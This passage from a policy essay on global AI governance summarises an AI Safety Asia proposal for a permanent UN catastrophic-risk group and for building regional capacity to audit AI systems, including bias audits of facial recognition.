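A proposal from Asia relies less on bans. In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, written for the non-governmental organisation AI Safety Asia, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) propose giving the Dialogue a permanent group on catastrophic risk, with members from every region and the power to commission technical assessments. Like the G77, they call capacity-building the foundation of AI governance, and they want countries to train regulators, judges, auditors and incident responders. They argue that a country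 that can't evaluate a frontier model or detect a biased one is a problem for everyone, because harms there may go unnoticed.

Training local experts to audit AI systems would give the G77 and the people worried about catastrophe something they both want. A survey respondent quoted in CIVICUS's *AI and Civil Society* said that their organisation had no local experts to audit companies' systems for bias, so it could not credibly challenge powerful users of facial recognition. The training would help with present harms almost immediately, and some of the experts could later learn to test frontier models if the developers gave them access.
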